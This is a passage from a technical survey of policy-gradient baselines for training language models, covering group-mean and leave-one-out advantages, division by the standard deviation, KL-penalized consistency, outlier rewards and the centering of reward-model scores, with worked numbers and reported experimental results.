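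The two results are compatible because TOPR's effective proportion describes only the weights at the start. Suppose correct answers begin with 20 per cent of the weight and wrong answers with 80. Once every wrong answer has become ten times less likely, their combined weight under TOPR falls from 80 to 8, and correct answers hold $20/28$, or 71 per cent, of the total. Under plain REINFORCE the split would still be 20 to 80. TOPR can therefore push hard at first against wrong answers that the policy still writes, without pushing them down forever.

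The best proportion may also depend on how much weight each question gets in training. Suppose one in ten answers to a hard question is correct, and nine in ten answers to an easy one are. At a baseline of 0.6, each correct answer has a weight of 0.4 and each wrong one a weight of 1.6, so ten answers give the hard question a total weight of 14.8 and the easy one 5.2. At a baseline of −1, the totals are 2 for the hard question and 18 for the easy one. Le Roux and colleagues suggest that extra work on hard questions improves generalization, but the experiment can't separate this benefit from that of a better balance between raising the probability of correct answers and lowering that of wrong ones.

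Further tests examined the two halves of TOPR. When correct answers had a small share of the weight, TOPR could recover correct answers it had suppressed, but a version that also faded pushes on correct answers could not. At its best setting, the fading version reached a slightly higher peak accuracy. Removing the cap of 1 on the ratio made little difference to accuracy under default settings, partly because the software limited the length of each gradient. With that limit relaxed and 60 per cent of the answers wrong, the uncapped version produced 31 per cent bad solutions, up from 12 per cent before training, while TOPR still improved on the original model.

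Capping importance ratios also stops the baseline from cancelling on average. If the same cap applies to all outputs, a positive baseline adds an upward push to the probability of any output whose ratio is already above the cap. Higher baselines then make the policy more deterministic, whereas Chung and colleagues found the opposite with fresh samples.

### When the group mean is the right baseline

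Many developers train successfully on somewhat stale data with the group mean as baseline. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) presents a theory that identifies one setting where this makes sense. In this theory, an update is consistent if it does not change the optimal policy once training has reached it.

They proved that only two designs can be consistent within a broad family of updates built from importance weights, a KL penalty and a prompt-dependent baseline. One multiplies each update by the importance ratio of the whole answer, which makes the baseline harmless again. But that ratio is a product over all the tokens. If every token in a 1,000-token answer is 1 per cent more likely under the model being trained than under the model that generated it, the ratio is about 21,000, so a few answers dominate the update.

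The other design subtracts the KL penalty from the reward and uses the optimal policy's penalized value as the baseline. The average penalized reward of a group provides this baseline automatically. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the optimal policy is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the penalized reward gives

$$r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \beta\log Z$$

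The right-hand side is the same for every output. At the optimum, an output with a higher reward has a correspondingly higher penalty, so all the advantages are zero no matter which model wrote the outputs.

If the behaviour policy in the earlier three-output example is the reference model and $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy has probabilities of about 0.14, 0.70 and 0.16. The penalized rewards are $1 - \log(0.1425/0.1)$, $0.8 - \log(0.7002/0.6)$ and $0 - \log(0.1573/0.3)$, and all three equal 0.65. Without the penalty, the rewards stay at 1, 0.8 and 0, so no baseline can make all the advantages zero.

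The KL penalty also keeps the update from pushing the model indefinitely. Cao and colleagues showed that following this update is equivalent to minimizing the variance of the penalized rewards within each prompt's group, and a variance can't go below zero. The runs in which Llama collapsed with the baseline at the group mean had no KL penalty, so they don't contradict the theory.

#### A lower baseline as pessimism

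A low variance on the training data doesn't guarantee a good policy. Suppose the policy halves the probability of every answer in the data and gives the freed probability to answers that never appeared. Each penalized reward in the data rises by the same $0.69\beta$, so the variance and the loss stay the same, even though the policy could now be writing very bad answers half the time.

Lowering the baseline by a small amount $\delta$ closes this gap. It adds $\delta\,\nabla\log\pi(y)$ to the update for every sampled answer, good or bad. This added term is ordinary supervised training on the data with weight $\delta$, and it encourages the policy to keep its probability on answers that the data contain. Researchers who train policies on fixed datasets call this pessimism, because it treats poorly covered outputs as probably bad. Cao and colleagues showed that, under certain conditions, the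 shifted update finds the policy that does best against the least favourable reward model still consistent with the data.

The shift also weakens the data requirements. With the group mean as the baseline, the paper's bound on how far the policy falls short of the optimum requires data that cover every policy the model could represent. With a suitable shift, the data need only cover the policy used for comparison. For $n$ prompts with $m$ answers each, the paper prescribes a shift of $(m-1)/(2m\sqrt{n})$, or about 0.004 for 10,000 prompts with eight answers. That is far smaller than the 0.1 used in the Llama runs, where the lower baseline also had to prevent collapse without a KL penalty.

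Cao and colleagues tested the prediction on a decision tree with six successive choices between a good action (reward +1) and a bad one (reward −1). The behaviour policy chose the good action 97 per cent of the time, and each dataset had 128 groups of eight runs through the tree. The table shows how far the median penalized reward fell below that of the optimal policy.

| Amount subtracted from the group mean | Shortfall, in thousandths |
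|---|---|
| 0 | 1,366 |
| 0.0039 | 2.69 |
| 0.0387 (prescribed) | 0.239 |
| 0.309 | 4.06 |
| 3.87 | 42.5 |
| Imitation of the data only | 57.4 |

Without a shift, the trained policy averaged 0.85 actions per run that never appeared in the data at that point in the tree. Even a tenth of the prescribed shift removed most of the problem, while very large shifts turned training into imitation. When the optimal policy often needed actions that were rare in the data, the shift barely helped, reducing the shortfall from 0.782 to 0.769.

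The guarantee rests on assumptions that real language models may not meet. Each action must lead to a predictable next state, which is true of adding a token to a text but not of calling a tool with unpredictable results. The model must be able to represent the optimal policy, and penalized log-ratios must stay within fixed limits. The model must also be able to represent any blend of two policies it can represent, where blending means multiplying powers of their whole-answer probabilities and rescaling. Cao and colleagues say that this last condition may fail for models that assign probabilities token by token, and they leave it as an open problem. Their bounds also apply to the policy that minimizes the loss, which gradient training of a large network might not find.

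### When the samples are deliberately bad

A low baseline keeps the policy near the behaviour policy, which helps only if the behaviour policy is good. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, studied a case where it isn't. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes harmful outputs rare, then has little chance to reduce them further because the policy seldom samples them. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained a second model to find low-reward outputs that the policy might still produce, so that they could lower the probability of those outputs directly.

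They first tried applying REINFORCE to these samples, with the samples' own mean reward as the baseline. This worked badly because the policy quickly learned to write outputs that were bad but not the worst. For example, if the second model finds three outputs with rewards of −9, −8 and −7, their mean is −8, so the output with a reward of −7 gets an advantage of +1, and training makes it more likely.

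Arnal and colleagues' theorem helps to explain the failure, although it assumes a fixed behaviour policy and Zhao and colleagues' samples changed along with the policy. The theorem guarantees only an improvement over the behaviour policy, so a policy that was already much better could still deteriorate in training. A lower baseline would make the problem worse by pulling the policy more strongly towards the bad outputs.

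Raising the baseline helps. If the policy's own outputs average a reward of 2, using 2 as the baseline gives the three bad outputs advantages of −11, −10 and −9, and training makes all three less likely. Zhao and colleagues showed that raising the baseline above the samples' mean is equivalent to adding the same downward push to every sample, with a strength equal to the increase. In preliminary tests, a baseline equal to the policy's own expected reward performed about as well as the push alone, so they chose the push because it was simpler. Their method, RePULSe, combines the push with ordinary RLOO on the policy's own samples, and the RLOO part maintained average quality.

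In a small test, DistilGPT2 completed the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens, so Zhao and colleagues could calculate the exact probability of a bad word. With PPO and RLOO, this probability fell quickly and then levelled off. With RePULSe, it kept falling and ended much lower, with nearly the same average reward. On models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters, RePULSe also gave a better trade-off between average reward and the frequency of very bad outputs, despite making half as many policy updates for the same number of samples.

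Those experiments used strong KL penalties and ran nearly to convergence. With weaker penalties, standard methods that made twice as many policy updates did much better than RePULSe. Zhao and colleagues expect RePULSe to overtake the standard methods with enough training, but they didn't have the computing power to check.

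## How do group averages and standard deviations change the balance?

Zhao and colleagues had to choose their baseline by hand because a second model had found the samples. RLOO and GRPO calculate the baseline from the answers in each group. They do this slightly differently, but GRPO's division by a standard deviation changes training much more than that difference does.

### The group mean and the leave-one-out mean

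RLOO leaves the judged answer's own reward out of the average, while GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, includes it. As Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison point out in *Le Critique* (2026), the two advantages still differ only by a constant factor. For $K$ answers with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_K$,

$$R_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_j R_j = \frac{K-1}{K}\Big(R_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i} R_j\Big)$$

The left side is the group-mean advantage, and the bracket on the right is the leave-one-out advantage. For the four answers with rewards of 7, 8, 9 and 10, RLOO gives advantages of −2, −0.67, +0.67 and +2. The group mean gives −1.5, −0.5, +0.5 and +1.5, each three quarters as large. Raising the group-mean method's learning rate by one third would make the two methods identical. The bias of order $1/N$ that Li and colleagues called negligible therefore only makes the step slightly shorter, without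 changing its direction. The net weight for each prompt is zero under both methods.

Estimating the mean from a group adds some noise, but not much. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) compares the leave-one-out estimator with an ideal one that uses the policy's true mean reward, and finds that the extra error shrinks with the square of the group size. Larger groups soon bring little further benefit. Venkatraman and colleagues calculate that if half of all answers are correct, the leave-one-out mean has a standard error of 0.19 with eight answers and 0.13 with sixteen. Doubling the group in this way halves the number of different prompts in a batch of fixed size.

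*From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2026) directly tested a baseline that ignores the prompt's difficulty, replacing GRPO's group mean with a fixed 0.5 for rewards of 1 and 0. Accuracy was clearly lower than with the group mean and declined late in training. The fixed baseline makes the net weight positive on prompts the policy usually gets right and negative on those it usually gets wrong.

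### What division by the standard deviation does

The original version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If a share $p$ of the answers is correct, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. A correct answer then gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and a wrong one gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantages before division (correct, wrong) | Total push, ignoring signs | Advantages after division (correct, wrong) | Total push, ignoring signs |
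|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.875, −0.125 | 1.75 | +2.65, −0.38 | 5.29 |
| 4 | +0.5, −0.5 | 4 | +1, −1 | 8 |
| 7 | +0.125, −0.875 | 1.75 | +0.38, −2.65 | 5.29 |

(Some software uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by $K-1$ instead of $K$. One success in eight then gives +2.47 and −0.35.)

The upward and downward pushes still balance because they are all divided by the same number. But an answer that differs from the rest of its group now gets a very large push. In the last row, that answer is the only wrong one, and the push can cause strong squeezing if its tokens are unlikely.

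Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each prompt counts. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that when each group is divided by its own standard deviation, every group with mixed results gets the same total of squared advantages, however much its rewards vary. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, as REINFORCE++ does, gives more weight to groups with more varied rewards. For groups of eight with right-or-wrong rewards, the choice between the two methods changes the relative weight of two mixed groups by a factor of at most 1.51.

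The effect grows with the size of the group. In a very large group, dividing by the standard deviation multiplies a prompt's gradient by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 for a success rate of 50 per cent and about 10 for 1 per cent. The scaled gradient is the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, so training maximizes the average of that function instead of the average success rate. Raising one prompt's success rate from 1 to 2 per cent then counts about four times as much as raising another's from 50 to 51.

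### The case against dividing

GRPO also divides each answer's update by the answer's length. Suppose a correct answer has 500 tokens and an advantage of +1, and a wrong one has 1,000 tokens and an advantage of −1. Training pushes each token of the wrong answer half as hard as each token of the correct one, so the net weight at their shared first context is positive. According to a summary in *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (Suk and Duan, 2025), a 2025 variant called Dr. GRPO drops the divisions by length and standard deviation because they can bias the policy's updates. It keeps only the subtraction of the group mean.

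For right-or-wrong rewards, dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of a prompt's update but not its average direction, because all the correct answers in a group share one weight and all the wrong ones share another. The dispute over whether to divide is therefore about how much each prompt should count.

Dividing by the standard deviation causes more trouble when rewards are finely graded. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to one with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. After division, both have advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22. In its experiments, rewards rose faster and peaked higher without division. However, the undivided version multiplied every advantage by 6, so groups with a standard deviation above one sixth got larger updates than division would have given them. This may explain some of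 the faster progress.

If the rewards are noisy estimates, dividing by the standard deviation can turn a meaningless difference into a large update. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* notes that when seven answers tie and an eighth scores slightly higher, the eighth gets the same +2.47 advantage as a lone correct answer. With only two answers per prompt, division removes all information about the size of the difference. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studied rewards that depend on the other answers in the group, such as a bonus for diversity. Division shifted the predicted final probabilities by up to 0.19, and a trained 9-billion-parameter model came within 0.01 of the predictions. On a survey of public opinion, division made little difference.

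### The case for dividing

Without division, a prompt can have almost no influence on training even when the policy handles it badly. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the length of a prompt's expected gradient is at most

$$6\,L\,\gamma\,\sigma^{2/3}$$

where $L$ is the length of the output, $\gamma$ measures how strongly the model's weights affect its logits, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward. If the policy almost always writes equally bad answers, $\sigma$ is close to zero and so is the gradient.

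They found many such prompts in three of the seven datasets of a text-generation benchmark. On two of them, PPO tended to change a prompt's average reward more if its rewards had varied more at the start, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.46. For supervised training, the correlations were only 0.05 and 0.16. The optimizer, Adam, rescales the gradient of each batch, but this doesn't increase one prompt's contribution relative to another's. A short supervised stage before reinforcement learning did help. On some datasets, supervised training on 1 per cent of the prompts let reinforcement learning reach 96 per cent of the reward it achieved after supervised training on all of them.

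Dividing by each group's standard deviation partly corrects for small gradients on prompts the model rarely answers correctly. For right-or-wrong rewards, Suk and Duan write a prompt's gradient as $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate, times the difference between the average directions that favour correct and wrong answers. At a success rate of 1 per cent, $p(1-p)$ is about 0.01, and dividing by the standard deviation raises it to about 0.1 in a large group. But rescaling doesn't help when all the rewards in a group are identical, and at that success rate 92 per cent of groups of eight contain no correct answer.

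In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) make a more general argument for dividing by the standard deviation. Safe step sizes are smaller where the gradient changes quickly, and they proved that for each prompt this rate of change is at most proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives larger steps to prompts where larger steps are safe. It improves their convergence bound if the standard deviation averages less than 0.4 over prompts and training steps, which corresponds to success rates below 20 or above 80 per cent. The proof assumes exact gradients, one correct answer per prompt and no interference between prompts.

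In one set of experiments with 1.5-billion-parameter models, dividing by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards beat both dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch and not dividing at all. Most of the gain came in the middle of training, when prompts differed most in how much their rewards varied. With 7-billion-parameter models, the three choices were statistically indistinguishable.

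Leaving out the division can also fail badly when the reward has several parts. *GDPO* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools, with separate rewards for correctness and format. Averaged over five runs, the model used the right format 4.7 per cent of the time before training, 76.3 per cent after GRPO and 0 per cent after GRPO without division. Accuracy was similar with and without division, at 30.2 and 29.3 per cent. Perhaps division helped by enlarging the updates from groups whose answers differed only in format. Normalizing each reward separately before adding them worked best, with 80.7 per cent correct format and 32.8 per cent accuracy.

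### Step size and collapse

Suk and Duan also show how a correct direction can lead to collapse. For a step of size $\eta$ on one prompt, the log-odds of a correct answer change by approximately

$$\eta\,\Delta + \eta^2\,(\text{Var}^+ - \text{Var}^-)$$

Here $\Delta$ measures how well the step separates correct answers from wrong ones, and $\text{Var}^+$ and $\text{Var}^-$ measure how unevenly the step affects the log-probabilities of answers within each class. There are usually many more wrong answers than correct ones, so $\text{Var}^-$ is likely to be larger and the second term negative. A small step still improves the policy because $\eta^2$ is tiny. With a large step, the second term can outweigh the first, since some wrong answers gain more probability than the correct ones. Suk and Duan constructed a case in which every update points in the right direction, yet the success rate falls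 at every step until it reaches zero.

They then derived a limit on step size that guarantees improvement. The limit shrinks as answers get longer and as the success rate approaches 100 per cent. GRPO's division by length fits the way the limit changes with answer length, but its division by the standard deviation conflicts with the way the limit changes with success rate. Relative to the limit, GRPO's step is three times as large at a success rate of 90 per cent as at 50 per cent, and ten times as large at 99 per cent. Dr. GRPO's step stays roughly in proportion to the limit as success rises but doesn't shrink for longer answers.

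Suk and Duan suggest that this overshooting explains why training often stalls short of perfect accuracy. This is still a hypothesis, because a step above the limit isn't certain to fail, and their experiments used plain REINFORCE on a bandit problem with 100 arms. Their analysis also conflicts with that of Ge and colleagues, which supports larger steps as a prompt's success rate nears 100 per cent. The two analyses rest on different assumptions, and neither set of experiments resolves the conflict.

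### Are group-relative advantages biased?

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, argue that group averages are systematically biased for hard and easy prompts. If all the answers in a group have the same reward, every advantage is zero, so the policy learns only from groups with mixed rewards. In those groups, the average is a skewed estimate of the success rate.

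Suppose a policy solves a problem 10 per cent of the time and writes eight answers. About 43 per cent of such groups contain no correct answer. The average reward in the mixed groups is

$$\frac{p-p^K}{1-p^K-(1-p)^K} = \frac{0.1}{0.57} \approx 0.18$$

The terms in $p^K$ are negligible here. The baseline is therefore too high for hard prompts and, by symmetry, too low for easy ones. If the success rate is below one in eight, the baseline is too high in every group of eight with both correct and incorrect answers, because at least one in eight is correct. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model learns too little from hard prompts and exploits easy ones too much.

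But the identity between GRPO and RLOO shows that subtracting the group mean only shrinks the average update, without changing its direction. Both claims are true because they refer to averages over different sets of groups. For the same prompt, the average advantages are as follows.

| Answer | True success rate as baseline | Group mean, mixed groups only | Group mean, all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
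| Correct | +0.900 | +0.788 | +0.788 |
| Wrong | −0.100 | −0.168 | −0.088 |

Wrong answers get too large a push in mixed groups and no push in groups with no correct answer, and these two errors offset each other. Apart from rounding, the last column is seven eighths of the first. Yang and colleagues themselves say the baseline is unbiased when all groups are counted.

Discarding the uniform groups doesn't change the balance, because they contributed nothing to the update. Some trainers, including DAPO, replace them with mixed groups from other prompts. Without division by the standard deviation, this replacement increases the average update by the same factor for every prompt. A hard prompt produces fewer mixed groups, but their average gradient is correspondingly larger.

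Yang and colleagues' remedy gives hard prompts more weight and easy ones less, judging difficulty from the training history. They report better scores on five mathematics benchmarks. The average update had no directional bias to correct, so the gain more likely comes from the emphasis on hard prompts.

### Borrowing from other prompts

Uniform groups still waste computing time. In one of Niu and colleagues' runs, the share of mixed groups fell below 40 per cent late in training. Han, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *EBPO*, get some use out of the others by combining the group mean with the policy's average over all prompts:

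$$b = (1-S)\,\bar r_{\text{group}} + S\,\bar r_{\text{all}}, \qquad S = \frac{\sigma^2/K}{\sigma^2/K+\tau^2}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of rewards within groups and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the group means. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls noisy estimates towards a common average. The pull is strongest when groups are small or prompts are similar in difficulty.

Suppose $S$ is 0.25 and the policy solves 40 per cent of all problems. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, the baseline is 0.1 and each answer gets an advantage of −0.1. If all eight are correct, the baseline is 0.85 and each gets +0.15. (EBPO then normalizes these advantages over the batch.) The advantages within a group no longer sum to zero, but to −0.8 in the first case and +1.2 in the second. On fresh samples, the average update before normalization rises only slightly, from 0.875 to about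 0.906 of the true gradient. The possible benefit is lower noise. On stale samples, the nonzero sums would also change the average direction of the update.

Han and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with groups of different sizes. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, in per cent.

| Answers per prompt | GRPO | EBPO |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.7 | 64.4 |
| 8 | 54.3 | 65.5 |
| 16 | 63.2 | 64.6 |
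| 32 | 62.9 | 62.4 |

EBPO's advantage disappears in large groups, as one would expect if it works by steadying noisy averages. But the largest gap, 11 points, depends on GRPO doing worse with eight answers than with four, which the theory doesn't predict. In Niu and colleagues' experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO improved slightly as groups grew, scoring 54.1, 54.3 and 55.4 per cent with groups of 4, 8 and 16. EBPO also replaced the group's standard deviation with a batch-wide one, so shrinkage may not account for all of its advantage. With four answers per prompt, EBPO's gains on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B were only 1.0 and 1.5 points.

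### Predicting the reward with a second network

A value network, like the one in PPO, provides a baseline that can rise after a promising step in an answer and fall after a mistake. It also works with a single answer per prompt. However, it doesn't force the upward and downward pushes on a prompt's answers to balance, and a poorly trained network can add noise.

Venkatraman and colleagues tried to improve the value network's predictions by giving it information that the policy didn't have, such as the solution to a puzzle. This adds no bias as long as the information doesn't depend on the token being evaluated. The network's input can also include the other answers in the group and their rewards, since the policy generated those independently.

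They trained Qwen3-4B on general reasoning puzzles, on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, and on Sudoku. Training with an ordinary value network led to more reward than training with the group mean on the reasoning puzzles, slightly less on the programs, and less on Sudoku. Giving the value network extra information led to the most reward on all three, with the largest improvement on Sudoku, where the network received the completed grid.

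Their second method, TETHER, mixes the two baselines:

$$b = (1-\rho)\,b_{\text{leave-one-out}} + \rho\,V$$

$V$ is the value network's prediction. The weight $\rho$ starts at zero and follows whichever mixture best predicted rewards in earlier batches. TETHER beat the ordinary value network on all four test tasks, which included formal mathematics. It beat the group mean on two tasks, matched it on one and did worse on Sudoku.

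Each result averages two or three runs, and the runs with a value network used more computing power than those with the group mean. For reasoning, they used four eight-GPU machines instead of two. They also needed two extra machines for the other tasks.

Ahmadian and colleagues found that PPO did best with $\lambda = 1$, the setting that relies fully on the actual reward, but Venkatraman and colleagues got clearly higher rewards on the reasoning puzzles with $\lambda = 0.999888$. At that value, about 40 per cent of the final reward reaches a token 8,192 positions earlier, compared with practically none at 0.95, the next-highest value that Ahmadian and colleagues tried.

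### One extreme score

A checker's rewards stay within fixed limits, but a reward model can occasionally score an answer far too high or low. Suppose eight answers score 1 through 8. Their mean is 4.5, so training makes the top four more likely. If the reward model gives the last answer 40 instead of 8, the mean rises to 8.5. The answers that scored 5, 6 and 7 now fall below the mean, so training makes them less likely.

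| Score | Advantage if the top score is 8 | Advantage if the top score is 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.53 | −0.62 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.37 |
| 5 | +0.22 | −0.29 |
| 7 | +1.09 | −0.12 |
| Top score | +1.53 | +2.61 |

These advantages are divided by the standard deviation, which limits the outlier's advantage but also shrinks the differences among the other answers. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) shows that as the outlier grows in a group of $K$ answers, its advantage approaches $\sqrt{K-1}$ and every other answer's approaches $-1/\sqrt{K-1}$. In a group of eight, these limits are +2.65 and −0.38, the same advantages as when one answer is correct and seven are wrong. At these limits, the policy learns nothing about which of the seven ordinary answers is better.

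*MC-GRPO* (2026) replaces the mean with the median, which stays at 4.5 in this example. The paper found that small groups often gave an answer's advantage the wrong sign, that the median reduced these errors most in groups of two and four, and that deliberately adding such errors made training worse. But the median leaves the outlier with a large advantage, so the pushes no longer balance, and their net weight in the example is +32 before division. Li, Tian and colleagues prove that moving the baseline alone can't solve the problem. If the divisor grows with the outlier, the other advantages still shrink toward zero, and if it doesn't, the push on the outlier can grow without limit. Their method therefore also caps how far any reward can lie from the baseline.

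Niu and colleagues replaced the scores with ranks, which are the same whether the top answer scores 8 or 40. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on writing tasks with two different reward models. Ranking raised its overall benchmark score from 72.9 to 73.6 with one and from 73.1 to 74.7 with the other. But ranking discards the size of every difference, so scores of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 again count the same as 0, 0.5 and 1.

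## Does the zero point of a reward model matter?

Ranking removes a reward model's zero point along with its scale. For a model trained on comparisons the zero point was arbitrary anyway, and it can differ from one prompt to the next. If $C(x)$ is any function of the prompt, adding it to every score gives

$$\big[r(x,y_1)+C(x)\big]-\big[r(x,y_2)+C(x)\big] = r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$$

so the Bradley-Terry loss stays the same. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, call two such reward functions equivalent. They point out that moving from one to the other can reverse any comparison between answers to different prompts.

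Training also doesn't correct the offset $C(x)$. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) proves that each pair raises one score as strongly as it lowers the other, so the changes to a prompt's scores sum to zero. The offset therefore depends on the network's starting weights and how it generalizes. Training a reward model on ratings of single answers does constrain the offset, because a wrong offset increases the loss.

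In practice, reward models' scores differ greatly between prompts. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured these differences in six open reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On HelpSteer2, a set of rated answers, differences between prompts accounted for 34 to 64 per cent of the variation in the models' scores, but about zero per cent of the variation in human ratings of the same answers. Three of the six models were trained on ratings, so the freedom in the Bradley-Terry loss can't be the whole cause.

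### One batch, two prompts

Suppose a batch contains two answers to prompt A, with rewards of 4 and 2, and two answers to prompt B, with rewards of −2 and −4. The average of the four rewards is 0, so using it as the baseline pushes the probability of both A answers up and both B answers down. Subtracting each prompt's own average instead gives the better answer to each prompt +1 and the worse one −1.

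The table shows one step of size 0.1. The policy has a separate logit for each answer. Before the step, it gives each sampled answer a probability of 10 per cent and an unsampled answer the other 80 per cent.

| Prompt and baseline | Advantages | Better answer | Worse answer | Unsampled answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, batch mean | +4, +2 | 18.7% | 15.3% | 66.0% |
| B, batch mean | −2, −4 | 6.0% | 4.9% | 89.1% |
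| A or B, prompt mean | +1, −1 | 11.0% | 9.0% | 79.9% |

With the batch mean as the baseline, B's better answer loses almost half its probability to an unscored answer, while the probability of A's worse answer rises by half.

These shifts cancel on average if the policy samples its own answers, because it usually draws the 80 per cent answer, which has the same offset. The offset also doesn't change the best policy under a KL penalty, since it multiplies every answer's weight by the same factor. But it does add noise to updates on fresh samples. The average squared advantage is 10 with the batch mean as the baseline and 1 with the prompt means, so using the batch mean makes the update roughly ten times as noisy if reward and gradient length are unrelated.

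With stored answers, the offsets don't cancel. The batch mean is 3 points below A's average reward and 3 points above B's, so the difference in offset puts the two prompts on opposite sides of the threshold in Arnal and colleagues' theorem. By that theorem, training on A is stable, while B's policy almost always ends up putting all its probability on a single answer.

### Fixed scores for truncated answers

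*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) explains that the reward model learns only from its output at the end-of-text token, so the reward is undefined for an answer that reaches the length limit before producing that token. Developers therefore give such answers a fixed score, which is −1 in that paper and −10 in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024).

Whether −1 is a penalty depends on the offset. Suppose each prompt in the example also has one truncated answer, and the trainer subtracts each prompt's average reward.

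| Prompt | Fixed score | Better answer | Worse answer | Truncated answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | +2.33 | +0.33 | −2.67 |
| B | −1 | +0.33 | −1.67 | +1.33 |
| A | −10 | +5.33 | +3.33 | −8.67 |
| B | −10 | +3.33 | +1.33 | −4.67 |

At −1, training on prompt B teaches the policy to run past the limit, and the truncated answer is reinforced the most of the three. No baseline can fix this, because the offset applies only to the finished answers and so changes which answer has the highest reward, as well as the average update. The same problem arises with any hand-set score for malformed or empty outputs.

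A score of −10 is low enough to be a penalty for both prompts, but like the outliers in the previous section, it makes the worse finished answer's advantage positive. If the trainer also divides by the group's standard deviation, the gap between A's two finished answers shrinks from 2 to 0.32. A moderate fixed score works better once the ordinary rewards have a known zero point.

### Ways of centering rewards

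The oldest practice is to subtract one number from all scores. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) shifted their trained reward model's scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes the same step for InstructGPT, using the labellers' demonstrations. A positive score then means better than the average human answer, so a fixed penalty of −1 makes sense on a typical prompt. The shift doesn't remove differences between prompts. In the two-prompt example, all four rewards would stay the same if the reference answers already averaged zero.

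Other systems keep adjusting the number during training. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* normalizes rewards with their running mean and variance, and *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the mean and standard deviation of the batch. Both methods adapt as the policy's rewards rise. However, differences in average reward between prompts inflate the standard deviation. In the two-prompt example it is 3.16, so dividing by it shrinks the 2-point gap within each prompt to 0.63. Subtracting each prompt's mean first would reduce the standard deviation to 1 and keep the gap at 2.

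A centering penalty works on the offset of each prompt while the reward model is still in training. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, added a term to the loss for each pair of a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big) + \eta\,\big(r(x,y^+)+r(x,y^-)\big)^2$$

with a small positive weight $\eta$. (They wrote the first term as an objective to maximize.) For prompt A the sum is 6 and the penalty $36\eta$. Shifting the scores to +1 and −1 brings the penalty to zero without changing the difference, so for a single pair the two terms don't conflict. With three answers to a prompt they do, slightly. Scores of 1, 0 and −1 have pair sums of 1, 0 and −1, and the penalty can fall further only if the scores move closer together.

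Eisenstein and colleagues needed the centering penalty to combine several reward models, because the median or minimum of the models' scores is meaningless if each model has its own offset. They were not testing whether centering steadies reinforcement learning. The penalty centers scores only for answers in the comparison data. For a new prompt, the offset depends on how well the reward model generalizes, and the policy's answers may be much better or worse than those in the data.

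The third practice subtracts the score of a reference answer to the same prompt:

$$r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\text{ref}})$$

Subtracting the reference answer's score cancels $C(x)$ exactly, for new prompts as well as old ones, but introduces an offset that depends on how good the reference is. If A's reference scores 3 and B's scores −5, the centred rewards are +1 and −1 for A but +3 and +1 for B. Zero now means that an answer is as good as the reference. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) uses a related method, where the reward is the probability that the answer beats a ground-truth answer. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, raising an answer's lead from 0 to 1 point adds 23 percentage points to that probability, but raising it from 3 to 4 adds only 3, so the reward for outdoing the reference soon levels off.

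If the trainer subtracts a group mean, these shifts don't affect the advantages of ordinary answers. They still matter for batch-wide baselines, fixed scores, and decisions that compare answers to different prompts.

#### What centering throws away

Filtering a dataset by score is one such decision, where the offset can be useful. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski pooled 1,512 answers to 378 prompts and kept the 30 per cent with the highest scores. On a human rating scale from 0 to 4, the kept answers averaged 3.20 to 3.33, depending on the reward model, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. Subtracting the average score of twelve reference answers to each prompt lowered these averages by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The ranking within each prompt stayed the same, but the selection included fewer answers from prompts with good answers and more from prompts with poor ones.

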